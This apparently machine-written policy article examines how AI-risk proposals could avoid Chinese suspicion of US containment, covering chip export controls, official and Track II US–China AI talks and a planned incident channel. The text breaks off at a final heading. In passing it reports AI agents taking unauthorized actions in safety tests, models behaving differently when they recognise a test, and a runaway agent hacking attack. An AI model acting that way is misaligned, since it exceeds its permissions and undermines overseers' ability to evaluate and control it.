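# How to design AI risk proposals that China would not read as containment

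## Why might Chinese officials read an AI risk proposal as containment?

Proposals for reducing the most severe risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from hotlines for accidents to limits on what developers may build. Many need China's agreement because Chinese companies, like American ones, build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and because an accident or attack in one country can cause damage in others. Chinese officials and scholars have suspected some of these proposals of serving containment, a policy of limiting another country's rise in power. That suspicion can lead China to reject a proposal even when it addresses a real danger.

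### The risks, the chips and the talks

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on vital infrastructure or loss of human control over an AI system. The worry centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic unveiled one called Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and at first let only selected institutions use it. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorized actions in controlled tests, with no known harm. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses both episodes.

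Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run such models. Compute comes mainly from advanced chips, which the United States has put under export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad). The United States first restricted individual Chinese firms. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to the hardware behind frontier AI in general, and it added rules in 2023 and 2024. According to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues' *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical support. A January 2026 rule makes some sales conditional on the US government taking a share of the revenue and the chips passing through the United States for testing. By mid-May the department had reportedly cleared about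 ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University researchers wrote *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance later that month.

Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track I talks are between governments, such as the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside experts. Track II talks involve only non-officials. A Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution in Washington have met 14 times since October 2019 in one Track II series, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States"; Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

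### The containment argument

In 2026, as the US and Chinese governments prepared to resume official talks on AI, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, read the warning as a sign of Beijing's biggest concern. The account is not a government ministry, but the Chinese side had already made a similar complaint in official talks at Geneva, where it rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" on AI, according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*.

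Spelled out, the reasoning behind such a warning goes roughly as follows:

1. The United States leads China in frontier AI.
2. US officials have invoked national security to justify restrictions on Chinese technology.
3. An agreement to limit AI development, written now, would hold each country near its present position.
4. So the agreement would preserve the American lead, and China has grounds to suspect that its American backers want exactly that.

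The conclusion that a proposal is containment combines a claim about its effect with a claim about American motives. If the United States leads and an agreement would freeze positions, the agreement preserves that lead even if every American negotiator is sincere. Only the claim about motives depends on the history of restrictions. A drafter who addresses only motives leaves the claim about effect unanswered.

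American officials themselves say the United States leads in AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke for Washington on AI during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world," as Semafor reported. He also said that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead," and that it meant to build American practices and "U.S. values" into AI models before spreading them to other countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reads that last remark as an ambition to set global norms, and that reading is hard to dispute. *Shared safety responsibility*, a 2026 China Daily article by the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, also acknowledges the US lead. Cai cites Stanford's count of 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025 against 35 from China, and adds that the United States is turning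 its technical lead into power over rules.

The American lead is fairly thin. In March 2026 the top American model beat the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on users' blind comparisons, and US government evaluators put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article by a participant in Track II talks, reports that some Chinese observers find the thin lead a reason for more suspicion, even though it leaves the United States less to preserve. They think Washington relies on pressure when it is far ahead and seeks negotiated guardrails when its margin is small. This view is hard to disprove, because they can take both American pressure and an American offer to talk as confirmation. About the only evidence against it would be an American act that gives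 up some of the US advantage.

The record of restrictions supports the argument. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities, describe the chip controls as intended to slow China's progress, and they themselves call the policy "containment." Whether proposals about catastrophic risk belong to the same policy is an open question. Dong argues that the two at least share a vocabulary. In Dong's account, terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use) and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy" and lend export controls "a respectable name." Dong's main evidence is access to Anthropic's Mythos, which Dong believes followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. That is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a company that feared misuse of a hacking tool might well start with institutions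 in friendly countries. Anthropic provided stronger evidence of a link on May 14, in the middle of the Beijing summit, when it published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the export controls to come within months of American models. A Chinese official could connect caution about frontier AI with tighter limits on China's chips without suspecting hidden motives, because the same company argues for both.

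The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agreement would freeze the two countries' positions, because that depends on its terms. A hotline for AI incidents would freeze nothing. A ban on training runs larger than today's would come close to a freeze if the country with more compute and better models kept its lead. A ceiling set somewhat above both countries' present models would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development in September 2026, Chinese and American critics disagreed about which country it would favor, so they cannot both be right. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) records that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook," while Trump denounced efforts to constrain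 AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

An agreement could hurt China even without a freeze. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that joint testing would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies, while others expect that a later US administration or Congress could use whatever China had accepted as evidence that it was "non-compliant." These fears depend on what inspectors see and how long American promises last, regardless of which country is ahead. Cai sees little reassurance in elections. In an interview carried by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she said that three successive US administrations had shared the premise that China is America's main strategic competitor in AI.

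### Concern about the risks themselves

People can distrust American motives and still take the dangers of AI seriously, and Chinese statements often express both attitudes in the same text. President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai called for keeping AI under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept." In May, analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, wrote that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the world toward an effective response. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes the essay. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements going back years, including a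 Chinese ambassador's 2023 plea to the UN Security Council that mankind keep "the ability to press the stop button." MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, chose the quotations to show willingness to cooperate, so they are not evidence of how high the risk ranks among officials' other worries.

Chinese officials probably don't see losing control of AI as a top priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That may be changing. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator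 had flagged loss of control, and risks at the intersection of AI and biology, as concerns.

*State of AI Safety in China*, a July 2026 report by the Beijing-based research and consulting group Concordia AI, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 (EconoTimes, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). It also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) had published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the previous year.

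"Any release" is a lenient test, since a single published result is enough to pass it. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted individual releases instead and got a much lower figure, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, one of the nine companies, more recently commissioned an outside evaluation of that model and could not revise or veto the findings.

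These figures cover researchers and companies, so they provide little direct evidence about officials. Still, they make it hard to sustain one version of the suspicion, that catastrophic risk is a foreign invention nobody in China would study without American prompting. American skeptics can also cite them, because China is asking others to take its pledges on faith while its developers seldom publish safety results.

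### Cai Cuihong's three conditions

In her article, published on May 14, 2026, during the Beijing summit, Cai describes both what China would refuse and what an acceptable arrangement would contain. She writes that China "will not accept being folded passively" into frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance that the United States defines alone. She argues that guardrails should instead rest on three principles.

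Reciprocity comes first. The two countries could exchange views on how to classify risks, report incidents, evaluate models and red-team them (deliberately try to make them misbehave). They could also agree on shared terms and compatible formats for evaluations. Cai rejects an arrangement in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. In Cai's view, one country's test results should not serve as the international standard of compliance. Nor should safety evaluation become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of training data, core engineering parameters or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

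She uses "boundaries" to mean a limited scope. The subjects she considers suitable include cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command. Civilian AI, cloud services, scientific exchange and open-source models should not become security matters merely because someone invokes "safety."

Openness concerns membership, which Cai thinks should extend beyond a few technological powers. She wants roles for the United Nations, international standards bodies and groupings such as BRICS, and she wants developing countries to share in the benefits as well as the rules.

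Cai's conditions are more demanding than they look. Bessent described the purpose of US–China talks as making sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Chinese developers have increasingly released their models with open weights, which anyone can download. A serious effort to keep powerful models away from criminals would eventually have to address open release, but Cai warns against treating open-source models as a security problem. Her reciprocity principle also makes it hard to verify that a party is doing what it agreed to do, because the most reliable checks tend to require the access that she refuses.

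These are a scholar's views, not government policy. Concordia AI gives the same caution about a roundup of Chinese expert opinion that includes Cai's article, but notes that such views help shape the domestic debate. The article appeared in China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, which suggests that the authorities did not object to foreigners reading it but does not commit Chinese negotiators to its views.

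### Credible, acceptable, effective

Discussions of "trust" between the two countries tend to conflate three properties that a drafter has to distinguish. A proposal is credible if the other side believes its stated purpose, acceptable if the other side would sign it, and effective if it lowers risk.

A Chinese official might be convinced that an American scientist fears uncontrolled AI and still refuse to open a Chinese company's model weights and code to a deep joint inspection, because the exposure would be the same whatever the scientist's motives. A bare declaration that humans should stay in control of AI would avoid that exposure, and nearly any government could sign it, but no developer would have to change anything.

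A government also doesn't have to trust its rival before it signs an agreement. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite imagery and on-site inspection so that neither side had to count on the other's good intentions. Dong argues that governments should cooperate first and rebuild trust afterwards, contrary to the usual advice. Xiao (2026) makes a similar argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. If they are right, China could accept a proposal despite considerable doubt about its authors' motives, provided that the terms would leave China no worse off if those doubts proved correct.

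Terms of that kind may be less effective. Tests that examine only a model's behavior are easier to accept because they don't expose the weights, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Dong proposes getting around this with cryptography, which can prove facts such as which model ran and what it did to an outsider without revealing the weights or data. Dong says the field is "still at an early stage," and that its benchmarks, tools and rules are far from settled.

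## What have official US–China talks on AI achieved?

The United States and China have so far promised each other very little on AI. By December 5, 2026, two and a half years after their first official meeting on the subject, the talks had produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a decision to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these obliges a developer in either country to test a model, delay it or show it to anyone. The record is still useful to someone drafting a proposal, because it shows where the two governments agreed and where they talked past each other, and because each usually published its own account.

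### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi arranged the first talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and mid-level officials held them in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Neither country expected tangible outcomes, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The talks produced none beyond a shared acknowledgment that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

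The delegations were oddly matched. According to Geopolitechs, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included Seth Center, the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

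Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage its relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans came for a professional exchange about AI risk. The choice of department is only modest evidence for this, because a foreign ministry may well put its regional desk in charge of a bilateral meeting whatever the subject. The Chinese delegation also included the agencies that regulate AI companies.

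The public statements are better evidence. In the American statement, quoted in Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), a National Security Council spokesperson said that the two sides had "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management" and that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC." She did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese statement, given in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and recorded China's protest against American restrictions.

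Both governments used the Geneva meeting on AI risk to raise other grievances. China complained about chips, and the United States complained about "misuse" of AI. Geopolitechs guesses that "misuse" referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that the White House had an election-year audience in mind.

The American and Chinese experts around the talks also had different concerns. According to Geopolitechs, the American experts wanted to know whether China took extreme risks seriously, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, and whether it would adopt the same standards as the United States. The Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and how far export controls would go. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, so the American question about standards must have seemed strange to them. Chinese companies had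 legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while American companies had made voluntary commitments that might not survive the next election.

The delegations in Geneva shared a topic but had not come to answer the same question. Whoever drafts a proposal could set one in advance, such as how each government would learn that one of its companies had lost control of a model. Diplomats who manage the whole US–China relationship will tend to respond to a safety proposal by raising other issues, including chips, so a technical proposal also needs a way to reach the regulators who would carry it out.

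### The nuclear sentence, November 2024

Six months later Biden met Xi for the last time as president, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The White House's wording doesn't mention AI, and read literally it would also rule out a launch system that ran on much older software.

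The United States had already made the Lima commitment on its own in 2022, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it, according to RSIS. China issued no such pledge in Geneva later that month, but neither side had gone there to negotiate a text, so the two meetings are not fully comparable. China's reasons for agreeing in November can only be inferred. It may have helped that the commitment was narrow, applied equally to both countries, required neither to give up any technology, and included nothing to verify.

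A narrow subject may have been necessary for agreement, but it can't fully explain the change, because the American request in May was just as narrow as the sentence in November.

The pledge required no sacrifice from China, but that also does little to explain the timing, because the same would have been true in May. A government with no intention of letting a machine order a nuclear strike loses nothing by saying so. The pledge is therefore little evidence of whether either side would accept a limit on something it wanted to do.

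Reciprocity looks more promising, although only China made a new commitment in substance, since the American one was already two years old. The form did change. In May an American official asked China to match an American pledge, while in November the two presidents affirmed a principle together. If Chinese officials share Cai Cuihong's dislike of standards that one side writes for the other to accept, the joint form removed an obstacle.

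The same rule also applied to both countries even though their arsenals differed greatly in size. RSIS cites a January 2024 estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones. A cap on numbers would have preserved the American advantage, as the containment argument predicts. A rule about who decides to launch doesn't limit how many warheads either country can build.

The lack of verification probably helped too, since neither China nor the United States had to admit inspectors to its nuclear command system. But it also means that outsiders can't tell whether either country is keeping its word. Like what each side had to give up, the lack of verification can't explain the change between May and November, because the earlier American request hadn't called for inspectors either.

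The wording changed, but so did the rank of the negotiators and the timing. Presidents can agree on a sentence that mid-level officials can't, and Biden was about to leave office. One case isn't enough to tell which change mattered. At most, a drafter should conclude from Lima that a principle both leaders affirm is worth trying after a request to "match" an American policy has failed, and that such a principle is easiest to agree on when neither side wants to do what it rules out.

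### The gap, and Beijing in May 2026

RSIS had warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks, and for more than a year that seemed right. Geopolitechs describes Washington after Trump's return as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and says that the real negotiations on AI concerned chip controls. The Geneva meeting had produced no joint project that officials on either side had to maintain, so it did nothing to prevent this drift. Even a routine task, such as a yearly exchange of definitions or incident statistics, might have given them a reason to stay in touch.

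AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had partly confirmed it in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other." Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices.

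China was the first to announce the dialogue, while the American president sounded doubtful, which suggests that Beijing does not regard every conversation about AI risk as a trap. But Beijing also stood to gain from the format. Guo spoke of the United States and China as two major AI powers with a shared responsibility, while Trump was telling viewers that America led "by a lot." Talks between equals suit a country that resents being told it is behind, and a dialogue without obligations requires China to give up almost nothing. Its readiness to talk is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits.

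American advocates of the talks sometimes made arguments that did not help their case in Beijing. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials believed the talks offered Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may be a good argument in Washington, but it comes close to confirming the Chinese fear of intelligence-gathering. Chinese experts can read such arguments in the South China Morning Post, so anyone defending a proposal at home should assume that the other side will hear them.

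### Washington, September 2026

Officials began to give the dialogue substance shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States. On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic and trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says in a single closing sentence that they also discussed AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, and said follow-up would continue there. The ministry named He and Bessent as the two sides' lead officials, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

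Bessent described the agenda more fully than the Chinese side did. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped the two sides would reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, some of them in cyberspace. This is a recognizable list of catastrophic risks, much more specific than anything either government said after Geneva.

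The summit followed from September 23 to 25. This time the two governments published statements that nearly match, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The differences are small:

- The White House said that the two countries "established" the dialogue, while China's State Council said that they agreed on its establishment.
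- The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.
- Washington called it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text does not use it.

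This was real progress compared with Geneva, where each side issued its own complaints. The two governments had evidently worked from shared language, and they did not let a disagreement over what to call the technology hold up the rest. A proposal can tolerate such differences in wording if they don't affect what anyone has to do, and here the two sides had to do little except talk and build a channel.

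The two presidents differed more in their own remarks than in their statements. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This could give a Chinese reader some reassurance, because a president who thinks guardrails would make America lose its lead is unlikely to be proposing them to hold China back. But the remark also suggests that he would reject any limit that did make the United States lose its lead, which is the sort of limit that would best answer the containment argument.

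At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This agreement is separate from the AI channel, though the two are easily confused. China's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the personal warmth between the two leaders. The gap after Geneva at least supports his view that stability needs more than that warmth.

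On September 28 a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but supported the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva. It has accepted bilateral talks under two American presidents but has refused to treat them as a substitute for the UN. A drafter would therefore do well to present a US–China arrangement as an agreement between two countries rather than as draft rules for the rest of the world.

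The change in who leads the talks may matter more than any of the wording. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry's North America desk and the American one from the national security staff. In New York, both leads were economic officials, a vice-premier and a treasury secretary, who also discussed tariffs that day. Officials of that rank can commit their governments to things that mid-level diplomats can't. They are also best placed to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut, which would make a deal easier to reach but could make it harder to keep the safety measure if the deal ended.

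### Shenzhen, November 2026

The weeks before the third summit were tense. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published on November 12, accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the coming summit. Spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles," according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

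Trump and Xi still met three days later. Their governments' accounts diverged much more than they had in September. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the two men agreed on. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what these would be. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

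The most concrete claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the summit that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting it in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

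These are different rules. The first would cover a drone choosing its target. The third would let a commander start an operation and leave every later choice to machines, because a human was involved in the launch. "Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word used in the nuclear sentence. A joint text would have required the two governments to agree on one version, but the Chinese readout does not mention military decisions.

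The evidence doesn't show that Bessent made up the agreement, and Xi's remark about human control is at least compatible with his account. The agreement he reported applies to both countries, takes no chips or models from either, and involves no inspectors. If those features were enough, China should have found it easy to include the agreement in its readout. The obvious difference from Lima is that this agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons to conventional warfare. When RSIS wrote in 2024, UN discussions on lethal autonomous weapons had gone on for a decade without a conclusion, which suggests that armed forces want autonomy in conventional warfare but not in nuclear launches. After Shenzhen, a narrow scope looks more important than it did after Lima alone. But the governments may just have run out of time, and a joint text could still follow.

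Drafters are safest treating an oral understanding as a topic for the next meeting rather than a commitment to build on. Beijing would be more likely to deny the Shenzhen "agreement" if a proposal cited it as settled.

### Has the SI Dialogue met?

The two governments have held at least one exchange that they appear to count as part of the dialogue. Both September statements refer to the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says that the "next round" would be in November. This wording implies an earlier exchange, most likely the New York meeting between He and Bessent, held a few days before the dialogue had a name.

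On November 10 Bessent said that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries the speech. Testing before release is a promising subject because it concerns what companies do, and officials can compare methods without handing over a model. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, likewise argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

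It is unclear whether officials held a separate session on this agenda in November. Neither Xinhua's readout of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions one. A photo caption with Abiri's article, published five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as set for November. If the presidents' conversation was itself the promised exchange, they are unlikely to have compared testing methods in any detail.

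Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to discuss the tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce there. Those subjects could easily crowd out AI, especially since economic officials are in charge of both trade and AI.

### The incident channel

The channel is the talks' most practical result, but the two governments have said little about how it would work. Bessent said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. As of November 17, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would happen after an alert, or what would count as a "serious" incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had raised much the same questions seven weeks earlier, on the day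 of the announcement.

A recent case shows why the threshold matters. In September, Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was to blame for a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese platform in the same way, the company would probably know first. The US government could warn Beijing only if the company told it promptly, and Bessent had said in May that everything American AI companies were doing with the government on safety was voluntary. Warnings from Beijing would likewise depend on prompt reporting within China.

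Governments may also hesitate to send an alert because it admits that one of their companies has lost control of something. Beijing has particular reason to hesitate. In the interview where he praised the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a Chinese warning could be used to support that argument. Washington might have a similar worry about how China would use an American warning.

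An agreement of a page or two could deal with much of this without covering chips or model weights. It would name an office on each side that answers at all hours, give a few examples of incidents that call for a warning, and list the minimum facts a warning should contain. It could also include a promise not to use a warning as grounds for new sanctions. That promise would be the hardest part to get, because Washington would have to give up a possible use of the information in order to receive it.

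## What have unofficial dialogues added?

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for more than four years before their governments met in Geneva. The organizers of these Track II meetings believe they helped bring about the official talks, but there is little evidence for that. There is stronger evidence that the experts found ways to discuss an accident without first settling which country was to blame.

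### How Track II works

The method depends on the participants having no authority. It goes roughly like this:

1. Experts and former officials meet in private and try out an idea, such as a rule about who may order a nuclear launch.
2. They look for weaknesses in it, often by working through an imaginary crisis.
3. They go home and tell serving officials what they heard.
4. The officials adopt the idea, change it or ignore it.

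Participants in unofficial dialogues can't commit their governments, so governments keep "total deniability," as former US official R. David Edelman put it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast conversation with China specialist Ryan Hass. He added that serving officials have little time for long dialogues and 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to work through the details.

The deniability of unofficial dialogues is useful when China may suspect a proposal of being containment. Chinese experts can examine it closely and report that it is unacceptable without Beijing having to refuse Washington in public. The American authors learn what is wrong while they can still change the proposal.

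Some dialogues give up part of this protection to reach a wider audience. One Track II dialogue on the digital economy, which covered semiconductors as well as AI, published its joint advice to both governments as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented dialogue series began with a session on AI at a security forum in Beijing in July 2019. Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and the two teams first met that October. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, gave this account at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

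The group published nothing for the first few years. According to Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, each team wrote memos before the early meetings, and the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners think their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they have a reason to skip safeguards to avoid falling behind. Chinese planners could reason the same way about Americans, and the memos made it harder for either side to justify skipping safeguards on these grounds.

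The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which the reader couldn't tell which country had caused the accident, and at in-person meetings the organizers put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices revealed what each side feared. A drafter could borrow Schneider's approach to test a proposal for bias by applying it to an accident that either country might have caused, then swapping the countries. Chinese readers will notice a clause that seems fair only when China is at fault.

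The agenda has moved from weapons toward AI itself. Early rounds covered target identification, training data and international law. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). The next round, in Munich in February 2026, covered the meaning of "loss of control" and misuse by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Seven months later, Bessent named runaway agents and non-state actors as subjects for the official dialogue. The experts may have influenced that choice, or officials and experts may have been reading about the same incidents. The series has also produced reports by each team and a glossary of AI terms.

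Hass and Edelman say that mutual interest, not mutual trust, has kept the dialogue going. In their account, the two governments distrust each other, but both fear that they will stumble into a war and that terrorists will get hold of dangerous AI. Meserole, by contrast, described a "high trust environment" among the participants. Both accounts can be right, because Meserole was talking about a few dozen people and Hass and Edelman about governments. A drafter should rely on the mutual interest, since the participants' trust in each other doesn't extend to officials who did not take part.

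The Chinese hosts put more weight on trust between governments. A Tsinghua CISS commentary on the restarted official talks argues that progress will probably depend on a minimum of mutual trust, and that both sides should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before a meeting. A shared interest kept the experts meeting, but at the webinar Xiao said that new sanctions had made even the unofficial dialogue harder and admitted that its progress had been somewhat limited.

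### The Thailand meeting

While officials met in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts gathered in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* interviewed Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and another American participant, a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

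The group had used an exercise in which a faulty algorithm causes one fictional country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The players soon saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe the death was an accident. The anonymous American thought this had been "a big eye-opener for the Chinese," who had preferred to discuss broad principles. This is one side's view of what the other learned, but it explains why the group moved on to the details of testing and accident investigations.

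Neither country would be likely to let the other's investigators lead an inquiry into its weapons. The experts therefore looked for standards that would let an outsider trust a country's own investigation, and trust the country to keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The planned US–China incident channel has the same problem, because a country that receives a message blaming an attack on a runaway agent has little reason to believe it without a way to check.

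### Did the experts prepare the ground?

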